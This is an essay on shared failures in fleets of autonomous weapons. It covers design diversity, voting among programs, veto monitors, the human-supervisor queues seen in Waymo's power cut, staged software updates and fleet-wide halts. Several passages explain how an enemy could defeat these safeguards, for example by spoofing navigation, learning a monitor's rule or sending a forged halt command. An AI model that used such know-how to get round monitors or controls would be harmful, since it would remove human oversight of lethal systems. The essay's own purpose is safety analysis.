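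Dividing a fixed collection does not solve this problem either. If two companies each collect 10,000 pictures, there is a 14% chance that neither set has a pipe lorry. Pooling the pictures does not change that chance, but if there is an example, both companies get it instead of perhaps only one. For this kind of fault, suppliers would do better to share their pictures of rare vehicles than to keep them private, although sharing would also pass on any examples that an enemy had planted. Division helps with other errors. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that two models trained on separate halves of the data can both be wrong at once less often than a single model trained on all of it is wrong.

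Reducing joint errors is useful if one design must confirm another's target before a weapon fires. It may be the wrong goal in a fleet where each machine fires by itself, because an error by either design can kill people, and training each on half the data would probably make both less accurate.

These results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions. Cohen and colleagues leave for later work the more direct approach of penalising models during training for making the same errors. They also defer the question of what happens when models start from a common, already trained network, as many real image-recognition systems do.

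### From text to targets

There is much less evidence of this kind for machines that identify objects. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues compared with people had all learned from the same photographs, so they are a poor guide to designs from companies with separate data.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, offer a way to measure how much shared errors limit the combined reliability of detectors that have to find several objects in one picture. They count the objects that every detector gets wrong, either by missing them or by reporting something that is not there. The share that remains is the highest reliability that any method of combining the detectors can reach, because voting cannot correct an error that every detector makes. The share that every detector gets right is the lowest reliability the combination can have. For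 example, suppose a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog, and two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The combined system will get one or two of the three right, depending on how it settles disagreements.

Nagao and Machida tested their measures on detectors for a simulated driverless car, varying either the models or the cameras. For a weapons buyer, the upper limit is the more useful measure. If four designs all mistake every lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, the upper limit for those lorries is zero, whatever voting rule is used.

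*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested general-purpose models that interpret images by having them click on items in a picture, then asking for a second click as a check. A second attempt by the same model repeated between 64% and 83% of the errors. When GPT-6.1 had clicked in the wrong place, its own second attempt exposed 4 of the 23 errors by disagreeing, while a different model exposed 14 and missed the other 9. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and it held when the models could zoom in.

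Copies of these models do not always make the same errors, because each answer involves some randomness. But this randomness would make a weapon's response to an ordinary lorry harder to predict.

Separately trained models can also share errors that have little to do with perception. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 pictures about which three such models gave the same confident wrong answer, such as that a visible object was absent or was a different colour, while apparently making little use of the picture. The researchers chose these cases because the models agreed, so the sample shows that this can happen but not how often. A model that answers from expectation would be dangerous at the front, where a lorry with a long load is usually a launcher until spring, when farmers start work and it may be theirs.

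One finding from text and code carries over to targeting. Designs developed separately, whether by students or machines, repeatedly made errors that were more alike than their individual error rates would suggest. Eckhardt and Lee's model explains why this should be common. It would be surprising if target recognition were an exception, since fog and dust make the same vehicles hard for every design to recognize.

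The size of the effect in weapons can't be inferred from its size in language models. Language models learn from much of the same public text, while weapons companies may have their own images and sensors, which could make their errors less alike. But there may be only a few dozen good photographs of a new enemy launcher, in which case every supplier would train on the same ones. Companies may also start from the same free image model before training it on military pictures. Either could make the weapons' errors more alike than those of language models.

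Buying from two suppliers is therefore weak evidence that their machines have different faults. To measure this, the army would have to test both designs on the same difficult vehicles and count how often both misidentify the same vehicle in the same way. Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so this takes more trials than testing either design alone. The trials would also have to include the spring traffic.

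## Fielding several designs: mixed fleets, voting and separate monitors

An army that has bought several designs can field a mixed fleet, in which each machine runs one design and its neighbours may run others. It can also install three designs in every machine and have the machine fire only if at least two of them classify an object as a target. A third option is to use one design to find targets and add a monitor, a separate and simpler program that can block an attack but cannot start one.

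Suppose company A's software mistakes a lorry stacked with irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher, and the software of companies B, C and D usually does not. Suppose also that each design has a 1% chance per month of meeting conditions that make all its copies err, as A's do in the season when lorries haul pipe.

### One design in each machine

In a fleet of 1,000 machines split equally among the four designs, A's fault makes 250 fire on pipe lorries, while the other 750 let the lorries pass. The commander can suspend the A machines and keep the rest in service. If someone compares the machines' reports, the mixed fleet also gives a warning that identical machines cannot, because an A machine and a neighbour of another design will report the same lorry as different things.

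However, partial failures become more common. If the designs fail independently, the chance that at least one fails in a given month is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, compared with 1% for a single-design fleet. The chance that all four fail is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. On average, 1% of machines err in both fleets, but the mixed fleet has smaller, more frequent failures instead of rare failures of the whole fleet.

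A mixed fleet can increase the risk to a lorry driver. If his route passes only one machine, his risk is the same in either fleet. If it passes one machine of each of the four designs, the chance that he meets a faulty one rises from 1% in a uniform fleet to 3.9%. For the same reason, a mixed fleet is a poor choice for a tense border where one wrongful shot could start a war.

The figure of one in 100 million also assumes that the designs share no cause of failure. Suppose a tenth of each design's failures come from a cause that affects all four, such as a wrong entry in a shared database. The chance of losing the whole fleet is then about 0.1%, which is 100,000 times higher, though still a tenth of the risk with a single design. Adding a fifth design would barely reduce this risk, because almost all of it comes from the common cause.

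### Three designs in every machine

With voting, A's program classifies the pipe lorry as a launcher, B's and C's do not, and the machine holds its fire. It attacks only if at least two programs make the same mistake. If each program has a 1% chance of failing in a month and the failures are independent, the chance of a wrongful attack is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If a tenth of each program's failures are common to all three, the chance is about 0.12%, four fifths of it from the common failures. If half are common, voting reduces the chance only from 1% to 0.51%.

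When the vote goes wrong, it goes wrong in every machine, since they all carry the same three programs.

| Arrangement | At least a quarter of the machines err | All the machines err | Average share that errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four designs, independent failures | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Four designs, a tenth of failures common | 3.7% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Vote of three, independent failures | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
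| Vote of three, a tenth of failures common | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With a modest common cause, the two arrangements are almost equally likely to fail completely, but voting also prevents most of the smaller failures. Voting therefore looks better on these figures, though "a tenth" may be optimistic. In the experiment with AI-written programs, many shared one geometry error, and a vote among three programs rarely removed it.

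The voting rule also affects how many real launchers the machine misses. If each of the three programs independently misses 5% of them, a majority vote misses about 0.7%. Requiring all three to agree would make wrongful attacks rarer still, but the machine would miss about 14% of real launchers.

Separate machines could also vote by radio, for instance when several drones watch the same road. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses similar votes among AI agents that approve changes to computer systems. Older theory on voting computers mainly sets a limit on how many an attacker may control. The paper adds a separate limit on how many participants may follow the voting procedure correctly but make the same mistake, perhaps because they share a model, training data or evidence.

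Suppose nine drones vote on whether a vehicle is a launcher. An enemy controls one drone, and up to four of the others might make the same mistake. A farm lorry could then get five votes, so the army should require at least six. If two of the uncompromised drones might fail to recognise a real launcher, it might get only six votes, so six is the only threshold that works. If five drones could share the mistake, the lorry could also get six votes, and no threshold would work. Identical drones would be worse, because all eight uncompromised ones could be wrong together. He and Yu conclude that adding different agents helps only if it measurably reduces the number that can be wrong in the same way.

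### A monitor with a veto

A monitor does not need to recognise launchers. It might block any attack on a vehicle moving along a public road, since launchers usually stop before they fire. A's software would still misclassify the pipe lorry, but the monitor would block the attack. Once the lorry had turned into a field and stopped to unload, the monitor would let the machine fire.

If nine out of ten encounters with pipe lorries happen on the road, this rule prevents 90% of the wrongful attacks. But if the machines also meet 40% of real launchers on the road, they will let those launchers go, and some of the launchers may fire on the army's own troops an hour later. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what other ways the army has to stop a launcher.

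The monitor has little in common with the neural network it checks, because it uses speed and position, not the load. The monitor and the network may still share a navigation signal, and an enemy who falsified it could make a road look like a field. An enemy who learned the monitor's rule would also keep launchers on the road for as long as possible. A bad map update that marked every road as a field would disable the monitor's protection on every machine at once.

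Simplicity helps engineers establish how reliable the monitor is. In 2011 Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby showed how to limit the estimated rate at which the main program and the monitor fail together, without assuming that they fail independently. A monitor with no faults never fails, so the chance that both programs fail on a random occasion is at most the main program's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the monitor has any fault. If the main program fails on 1% of occasions and engineers are 95% sure that the monitor is perfect, the chance that both fail is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%.

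Nobody could be 95% sure that a large neural network is perfect, but engineers might be that sure about a short program with a clear task. However, "perfect" here means that the monitor blocks every wrongful attack. The road rule would fail that test even if its code had no errors, because it lets the machine fire on lorries in fields.

### What airliners do

Airliners have used different designs for the same task since the 1980s. The Airbus A320's main flight-control computers come in two types, with different processors and software. Each computer has one channel that calculates commands and another, with separately written software, that checks them. If the channels disagree by too much, the computer disconnects and another takes over. *Diversity*, an overview by the Centre for Software Reliability in London, says that Airbus flight controls and various railway signalling systems had run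 for many years without reports of safety-relevant failures caused by software design faults.

At least one accident does not fit this record well. In October 2008 a sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight-control computers brief false readings of the angle between the wing and the airflow. The computers pitched the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. Australian investigators found a weakness in the algorithm that the computers used to process these readings. Having two teams write a program separately does not protect against a flawed rule in the specification they share.

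Boeing planned to have separate teams write the flight-control software for its 777 but abandoned the plan, partly because the teams asked so many questions about the specification that the answers were eroding their independence. One team then wrote the program, and Boeing used three different compilers to translate it for three kinds of processor. This protects against a faulty chip or compiler but not against a mistake in the program.

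Flight control is also an easier setting for this approach than targeting. Two programs calculating how far to move a control surface should give nearly the same number, so a large disagreement shows that something is wrong. But programs classifying a lorry seen through dust may disagree quite often even when none has a fault. When a flight computer is disconnected, another takes over, whereas a weapon that stops when its programs disagree may leave nearby troops unprotected.

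CSR also explains why the good record was hard to predict. The direct way to assess a diverse system is to test it as a whole, but having several programs doesn't reduce the number of tests this takes. To be 99% confident that a voting machine errs no more than 0.03% of the time, testers would need about 15,000 trials without an error. For a limit of 1%, they would need about 460.

### The Air Force's two drone aircraft

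The US Air Force plans to field a mixed fleet of armed drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and take directions from a pilot. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), both designs have fired a missile at a digital target and are due to take part in an exercise in December.

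The Air Force has already benefited from having two designs. On 6 April 2026 one of General Atomics' drones crashed shortly after take-off. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics stopped flying the design for about six weeks while it corrected the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that Air Force personnel flew Anduril's aircraft in an exercise during the pause. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, credited a "resilient, multi-vendor approach".

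That claim was fair, but the crash was an easy test of it because two aircraft with different weights are unlikely to share an error about weight. Misidentifying a target would probably involve the mission autonomy software, which is separate from the autopilot and chooses manoeuvres to carry out a person's directions.

The U.S. Air Force may end up with less variety in its mission autonomy software than in its aircraft. In early 2026 Shield AI supplied the software for Anduril's aircraft and Collins Aerospace supplied it for General Atomics', according to the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*, report that Shield AI, Collins and Anduril were still competing in June. The Air Force plans to choose one primary supplier by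 summer 2027. If that company's software goes into both designs, a fault in it could affect the whole fleet.

Three other companies are in the contract pool, and the Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies for six years. It could therefore replace faulty software with a competitor's, probably faster than it could replace an aircraft. That would shorten a failure but would not limit how many aircraft failed at the start.

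The suppliers must all comply with a government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, which lets the Air Force move software between aircraft. Mobility Engineering's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* adds that they use a common software development kit. An error in the kit, or an unclear passage in the standard, could lead several suppliers to make the same mistake. The standard also makes it easier to put one company's software in every aircraft.

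In its announcements, the Air Force does not say whether the suppliers use the same sensors, train on the same images or start from the same base model. The announcements, like the White House memorandum, present variety mainly as a way to get better products and avoid dependence on one company. Neither aim requires anyone to check whether the suppliers' software makes the same mistakes.

The number of aircraft designs may grow. Northrop Grumman is also competing, with its YFQ-48A, and the Air Force plans to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). Up to six designs could advance in the programme's next round (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*).

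### The Navy's boats

The US Navy has tested several combinations of drone boat and autonomy software. BlackSea Technologies' GARC has run software from both L3Harris and Anduril, and a rival company, Saronic, builds the Corsair. The July 2025 collision, in which one drone boat ran into another that had stalled, involved one boat from Saronic and one from BlackSea.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both this collision and the towing accident a few weeks earlier. The problems included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such faults can arise when one company's software controls another company's boat, even if each product works well by itself. But the collision is weak evidence against mixed fleets, because two identical boats could also have collided and the public account does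 not establish that the difference between the boats mattered.

After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The Navy had an alternative because some GARCs already used Anduril's software, though that software had failed in an exercise that May.

*The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, an extract from Manson's book, says that rival companies would start sharing safety lessons after the towing accident. This may make their products more alike, but partly by removing faults. If both companies correct a dangerous rule about keeping 80 metres from other objects, their products lose no useful variety.

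### Mixed swarms

Robotics researchers often report that mixed groups of machines cope better with trouble than groups of identical ones. Joshi, Chu and colleagues (2026) review this work in *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* and, like Scharre, warn that identical machines are likely to fail in the same way.

Most of the variety they describe is in role or equipment. In one of their simulations, two drones relay messages so the others can travel farther from the ground station. In another, a ground vehicle helps a drone map obstacles. They also cite CERBERUS, a team of walking and flying robots that won an American underground exploration contest in which rivals with only one kind of robot had struggled.

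These machines complement one another, but they are not several designs doing the same task. Their variety would not protect the pipe lorry if a scout and an attack drone ran the same recognition software. Dividing roles can even leave fewer spares for each role. If the same fault disabled both relay drones, every drone beyond direct radio range would lose contact.

Joshi and colleagues propose measuring a swarm's resilience as

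R = (1/F) Σ (performance under a failure / normal performance)

where F is the number of different failures considered and the sum covers all of them. A swarm that keeps 90% of its performance in nine kinds of failure and collapses in a tenth scores 0.81. One that keeps 80% in all ten scores 0.80. The index therefore ranks the swarm that can fail completely slightly higher, which is the wrong way round for a commander worried about a mass failure. It also gives a rare failure the same weight as a common one.

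The studies covered by the review use no standard measures, so the claimed benefits are hard to compare. The work involved is clearer. Different vehicles need different controllers, may communicate in different ways and use energy at different rates, and methods developed for identical drones often don't work for mixed fleets. If hardware differs, the operator also has to replace a lost machine with one of the same kind.

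### What several designs cost

Testers who need 4,600 trials to establish one design's error rate need 18,400 for four designs. Four designs also form six pairs, any of which may interact badly, and ten designs form 45. If an update to one design could change how it behaves around the others, testers have to repeat the trials of that design and of every pair that includes it. The army also has to stock parts and train mechanics for each design.

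Splitting a development budget among several designs can make each one worse. If four cheaper designs each fail in 2% of months instead of 1%, the average harm from a mixed fleet doubles, and the chance that at least a quarter of the machines err in a given month rises to about 7.8%. Voting is much less sensitive to weak designs. If a tenth of each program's failures are shared by all three programs, each could fail in almost 5% of months before their majority vote failed as often as a single program that fails in 1% of months.

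But voting makes every machine more expensive, because each one has to run three programs and may need extra computers or sensors. The expense may be reasonable for an aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars. It makes less sense for a small drone that destroys itself when it hits a target, and the army might do better to spend that money on testing or a simple monitor.

### Sagan's objection to redundancy

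The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. His article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, was about whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. In a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, he warns that adding a component can inadvertently create a fault that makes all the components fail, and that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

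A safety measure can itself cause a failure. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety at the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Similarly, an extra guard can help thieves get in, and an extra weapons supplier gives an enemy another route for a malicious update.

The damage such an update could do depends on the arrangement. It could turn a quarter of a mixed fleet against the wrong targets. In a machine where three programs vote, it would control only one vote, as long as the programs cannot alter one another or the software that counts the votes. A corrupted monitor could disarm the fleet or let the main program's errors through, but could not start an attack. An army can therefore answer part of Sagan's objection by limiting what each added component can do.

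Sagan also argued that people relax when they know that others are on guard. This fits the AWACS crew of 19 that let two fighters shoot down friendly helicopters quite well. Software does not relax when two other programs are voting, but the people who make and test it might. A tester at company B could let a doubtful result pass, thinking that A's and C's programs will probably get it right, while testers at A and C do the same. The army can require each program to meet the standard it would have to meet if it were used alone, although this gives up any savings from using cheaper designs.

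People may also take greater risks because they feel protected. Each joint in the space shuttle's boosters had two rubber seals, and some engineers and managers still regarded the second as a backup after NASA had formally stopped counting on it. In January 1986 NASA launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning. The cold stiffened the seals, both failed in one joint, and all seven astronauts died.

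Defenders of redundancy can point to airliners, and to the voting experiments in which separately written programs failed together but still did better together than single programs. Sagan's own work on nuclear weapons accidents can support either side, because none of the accidents caused a nuclear explosion, which could mean the safeguards worked or everybody was lucky.

The sociologist John Downer argues in *When Failure is an Option* (2009) that regulators' reasoning about redundancy contains ambiguities, so it predicts imperfectly how redundancy will work in practice. A second engine may still make an aircraft much safer, even if nobody can calculate exactly how much. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer asks why people can know how reliable jetliners are but not how reliable nuclear reactors are. Jetliners have flown many millions of hours, and their makers have corrected faults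 after accidents. A new weapon with three programs has no such record, so its buyer has to rely much more on calculations of its reliability.

A commander who trusts that calculation may use the weapon in more dangerous places. If voting cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.12%, each lorry is about eight times safer. But if the commander then moves the machines to a road with ten times as many farm lorries, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 20% higher than before the army added voting.

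## Human supervision, staged release and limits on fleet size

If an army cannot afford several designs, or tests four and finds that they all mistake the same lorries for launchers, it can still use identical machines and limit the damage from a shared fault. People can watch the machines and step in. The army can also restrict how many operate together, how far they travel, how many missiles they carry and how quickly new software reaches them.

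A human supervisor can recognise a load of pipe even if nobody anticipated it, which a simple monitoring program cannot do. But copying software costs almost nothing and training a supervisor takes time, so a few people will usually watch many machines.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo was running about 1,000 driverless taxis. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If the software cannot determine what to do, the car sends a request to a remote worker, who advises it on the safest action but does not steer it.

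Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 traffic signals without power that day. A car sends a request for confirmation at such a junction only occasionally, but so many cars did so at about the same time that the requests piled up. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. The mayor heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and asked Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road. The company suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

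The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and experts who spoke to the press suspected that some cars may have lost contact with the remote workers altogether. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, because more staff would have shortened the backlog but could not have helped a car with no signal. In either case, the power cut made the cars need help and also made that help harder to get.

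Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts. Its remedy was to send every car more information about outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue by consulting people less, which leaves more of the decision to software that every car shares. That is probably sensible for taxis that had already crossed thousands of dark junctions, but the same change in a weapon would mean firing without asking a person first.

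### Five supervisors and a thousand machines

Suppose five supervisors watch 1,000 machines, and each machine needs one minute of attention every ten hours. That comes to 100 minutes of work an hour, and the supervisors have 300 minutes available. If requests arrive at random, the standard formula for staffing call centres predicts that about 3% will have to wait, usually for less than half a minute.

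If all 1,000 machines request help at once, the same five people face 1,000 minutes of work, and the last machine waits 200 minutes. Even if only one machine in ten requests help, the last waits 20 minutes. Keeping the longest wait to five minutes would take 200 supervisors, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. An army that staffs for the average workload will therefore have too few supervisors when a common trigger appears. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills. An army could run a similar drill by making every machine request help in the same minute and timing the replies.

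The risk also depends on what a machine does while it waits for a human decision. If it holds its fire, the farmer in the lorry is safe, but parts of the front may go undefended for three hours. If it fires when nobody has objected within a set time, most attacks in a mass failure will go unsupervised. The American advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for time-critical defences. If the machines fired by default after five seconds, five supervisors could check perhaps five of 1,000 simultaneous attacks, and the other 995 would go ahead unexamined. If each attack needed approval, checking all 1,000 at five seconds each would take the supervisors almost 17 minutes. A minimum time per decision therefore does little in a mass failure unless there is also a limit on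 how many decisions one person can face at once.

ARI also argues that speed and people's tendency to trust machines turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Some evidence from war supports this. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person a targeting system called Lavender had picked out, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

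Supervisors can shorten the queue by grouping requests. If a supervisor notices that forty machines have sent requests about long loads on flatbed lorries, one ruling can answer them all. But if that ruling is wrong, it is wrong for all forty machines, as with the order that named the southern road instead of the northern one.

Five supervisors who judge separately preserve some of the variety in human judgement. Suppose each covers 200 machines and has a 30% chance of approving attacks on lorries carrying pipe. If their judgements are independent, all five will approve only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). In nearly every other case, at least one supervisor will recognise the pipe and can warn the others.

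This works only if the supervisors can see the pipe. If their screens show only an icon labelled "launcher, 99%", all five are likely to approve, because they have nothing to check the machine's mistaken label against. The captain of USS Sides accepted a wrong label in the same way. A supervisor needs the raw picture, and preferably a second source such as a scout's report. Video needs a much better radio link than a label does, so enemy jamming may block the picture but let the label through.

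### Limiting what each machine can do

According to Scharre, effective control requires an operator to be able to predict accurately how a system will behave where it is used, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it fails. Limits set before a mission mostly help the operator predict its behavior, or reduce the harm when a prediction is wrong.

The simplest limit is a cap on how many units operate at once. Suppose an army needs 1,000 machine-months of patrols, and each month there is a 1% chance that a common trigger makes each active machine wrongly attack a lorry. Sending out all 1,000 machines for one month carries a 1% chance of 1,000 wrongful attacks. Sending out 100 at a time for ten months raises the chance of meeting the trigger to about 9.6%, but only 100 machines would fire before the commander could ground the rest. The expected number of attacks falls only from 10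 to 9.6. Like a mixed fleet, the cap mainly replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent failures.

A cap may also be hard to keep. Commanders will want every machine in the air during a major enemy offensive, when all of them are likely to meet the same new vehicles, decoys and jamming.

Limiting the area where a machine operates reduces the variety of situations it can encounter, so testers can drive the actual roads and look for surprises. Limiting the time prevents it from continuing to operate after its instructions are out of date. The machine enforces both limits itself, so neither requires a radio link. But it needs a clock and a navigation system to do so, and all the machines may share a fault in either, as the Patriots and the F-22s did. An enemy who falsified the satellite navigation signal could shift the boundary for the whole fleet.

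Limiting ammunition is cruder but more dependable, because no software fault or false signal can add missiles to a machine. If a thousand machines carried one missile each instead of four, they could make at most 1,000 wrongful attacks before running out, rather than 4,000. Rearming also brings each machine back to people, who may have heard about the attacks on lorries by then. The drawback is that a machine working correctly also has to stop after attacking one launcher, even if three more are in sight.

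### Releasing updates to a few machines first

After its faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release updates of that kind in stages. An army with 1,000 autonomous weapons could likewise install new software on 20 of them and watch for faults for a week before updating the rest.

A trial on this scale is good at catching faults that appear quickly. If a fault has a 1% chance of appearing in each machine each day, independently, 20 machines have about a 76% chance of revealing it within a week. At 0.1% a day, the chance falls to about 13%. If the fault concerns pipe lorries and the trial takes place in winter, the trial will not reveal it. The test machines should therefore work on different roads and in different weather.

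Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, argues in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026) that testing driverless cars on real roads has been essential for finding hidden ways in which they fail, and that developers who tested military AI only in simulation could overlook something catastrophic. A staged release is one form of real-world testing, but with a weapon it exposes real people to any hidden fault. Developers could reduce that danger by first running the new version alongside the old one, without letting the new one fire, and examining every vehicle on which the two disagree.

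Delaying an update that repairs a known fault can also get people killed. Testing the corrected Patriot software for another week in 1991 would have left other batteries exposed for longer. An army might reasonably release a small repair to a deadly fault faster than a general improvement, but this would give developers a reason to describe improvements as urgent repairs.

### Stopping the whole fleet

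An automatic halt would suspend every machine after the first sign of a mass failure, as stock exchanges suspend trading. Its value depends on how quickly the failures occur. Suppose 1,000 machines are each going to fire wrongly, and someone needs three minutes to notice and send the halt. If the attacks are spread evenly over a day, about two will happen before the halt. If they are spread over an hour, about 50 will. If they all happen within a minute, the halt will come too late to stop any machine's first shot, though it can still prevent a second.

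The system also needs a way to detect failures. A machine that mistakes a pipe lorry for a launcher and destroys it records a successful attack, so its log shows nothing unusual. The army could set an alarm for an unusually high number of attacks in a short time, but a real enemy offensive would set it off too. If offensives come five times a year and a mass failure comes once in ten years, there will be 50 false alarms for each true one. An automatic halt would disarm the fleet mostly when the army needed it. A person therefore has to check the alarm before the fleet stops, or at least before the stop is extended, and this takes up some of the time that the automatic halt was supposed to save.

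An enemy might also cause the anomaly on purpose. US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into harming allies or civilians so that host countries would restrict American bases. If one such incident halted every machine on the front, the enemy would gain a military advantage as well.

Recalling machines takes longer than halting them. A machine can stop firing immediately, but one that is 50 kilometres away and travels at 100 kilometres an hour needs half an hour to get back. During the power cut, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A thousand drones returning to the same few landing sites would need similar planning.

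Halts and recalls both fail if the message does not arrive. ARI regards lost communications as the strongest military case for autonomy, since a machine that needs no orders can carry on under jamming, but it also points out that nobody can then step in. Designers have to choose what the machines do when they lose contact. If they keep fighting until someone tells them to stop, jamming prevents anyone from interrupting a shared fault. An enemy with a good jammer can disarm the whole front if the machines stop whenever they no longer receive permission to fight.

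| Limit | When communications are jammed | How it could fail across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on active units | Holds, because people control the launches | Commanders lift it in an emergency |
| Area and time | Holds | A shared clock or navigation fault, or a false satellite signal |
| Ammunition | Holds | Crews rearm the machines before anyone recognises the fault |
| Staged updates | Neither faulty updates nor repairs arrive | The trigger does not occur during the trial |
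| Automatic halt | Fails, unless machines stop when they lose contact | A fault in the software that receives the command |
| Recall | Fails, unless machines return when they lose contact | The same, or a navigation fault |

Even when the radios work, a halt command can fail across the whole fleet, because every unit uses the same message format and the same receiving software. A fault in that software could prevent every machine from stopping, and an enemy who learned to send the command could halt them all. A separate off switch of the kind Forethought proposes would avoid part of this problem, but every machine would still have the same switch, including any flaw in it.

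A safe default causes similar trouble when many machines follow it at once, as the drone boats off California did. An army could vary the default so that some machines hold their position and others withdraw, or give each machine a different delay before it stops. Some of the fleet would then still be working after the rest had stopped. But a few machines may also keep firing after a commander wants them to stop, and the troops beside them would have to remember how each machine behaves.

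### Correcting every machine at once

Once developers understand a fault in identical machines, they can correct every copy within hours, which no army of people can match. Waymo was updating its whole fleet within days of the power cut, and the update could also help cars in cities that had not lost power. An officer who learns that farmers are hauling pipe has to tell a thousand soldiers. Some will miss the message or not pay attention, and by the following spring some will be new and will not have heard it.

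Over several years this could outweigh a bad start. In the example of the farm roads, about 20 soldiers fired on pipe lorries. Suppose that forgetting and new recruits keep the number at 20 every spring. If the machines destroy 60 lorries before a correction reaches them and none afterwards, the two forces will have done equal harm after three springs, and the machines will have done less from the fourth. If all 1,000 machines fire before anyone can stop them, the harm will be equal only after 50 springs. The argument for uniformity therefore depends on the limits described above, because they determine how many lorries the machines destroy before they are corrected.

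Preventing a repeat failure also depends on somebody noticing the fault, understanding it and repairing it correctly before the conditions that triggered it recur. If each step has an 80% chance of succeeding in time, all three succeed only about half the time (0.8³). The chances vary greatly from one fault to another. Everyone noticed when the F-22s lost their navigation, and engineers found the cause within hours. If a machine overlooks disguised launchers, there is no wreckage to investigate, and if it uses a neural network, there is no faulty line of code to find. General Atomics took about six weeks to return its drone to flight after an error in calculating weight and balance, which is probably easier to fix than a fault in how a machine recognizes launchers.

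A temporary rule can help while the developers retrain the network. Within an hour, headquarters could order every machine to hold its fire on vehicles with long loads. The rule is simple enough to test quickly and would save the farmers, but if the enemy learned of it, they could get real launchers through by tying pipe to them.

### What the official rules require

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 already includes some of these limits. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) summarises it, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. The system must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

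Asking the operator is a sensible precaution for one weapon, but if the same trigger makes 1,000 weapons send requests to their operators at once, the requests will form the same kind of queue as those from the taxis in San Francisco. The Department of Defense directive sets no ratio of supervisors to machines and no limit on how many copies may operate together. An official reviewing a new weapon could count a fleet-wide failure among the "consequences of failures", but the directive does not require this.

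The directive also affects how quickly the military can correct a fault in a fleet. Changes to how a system operates require new testing, and the Department of Defense requires another senior review if the algorithms change substantially. These requirements protect against careless updates but could delay a good repair unless officials treat it as minor.

The White House's 90-day deadline for revising the directive ran out in early September 2026. Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for China's Xinhua news agency, that the government had not published a new version by late September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the White House also ordered a yearly review of the directive, which would give officials a regular chance to add rules for whole fleets or loosen the present rules.

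A US Senate panel has proposed putting more detailed requirements into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* lists them as human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets. The monitoring data could help supervisors see more than a label, and the records could help engineers find a shared fault afterwards. However, an army could have all of these measures in place on each of 1,000 machines and still have too few people to use them all at once.

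Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), allows AI in weapons but calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" when those weapons identify, select and attack targets. People can provide that involvement by supervising the system live or by setting its limits beforehand. The policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, but it has no specific rule about many units failing together.

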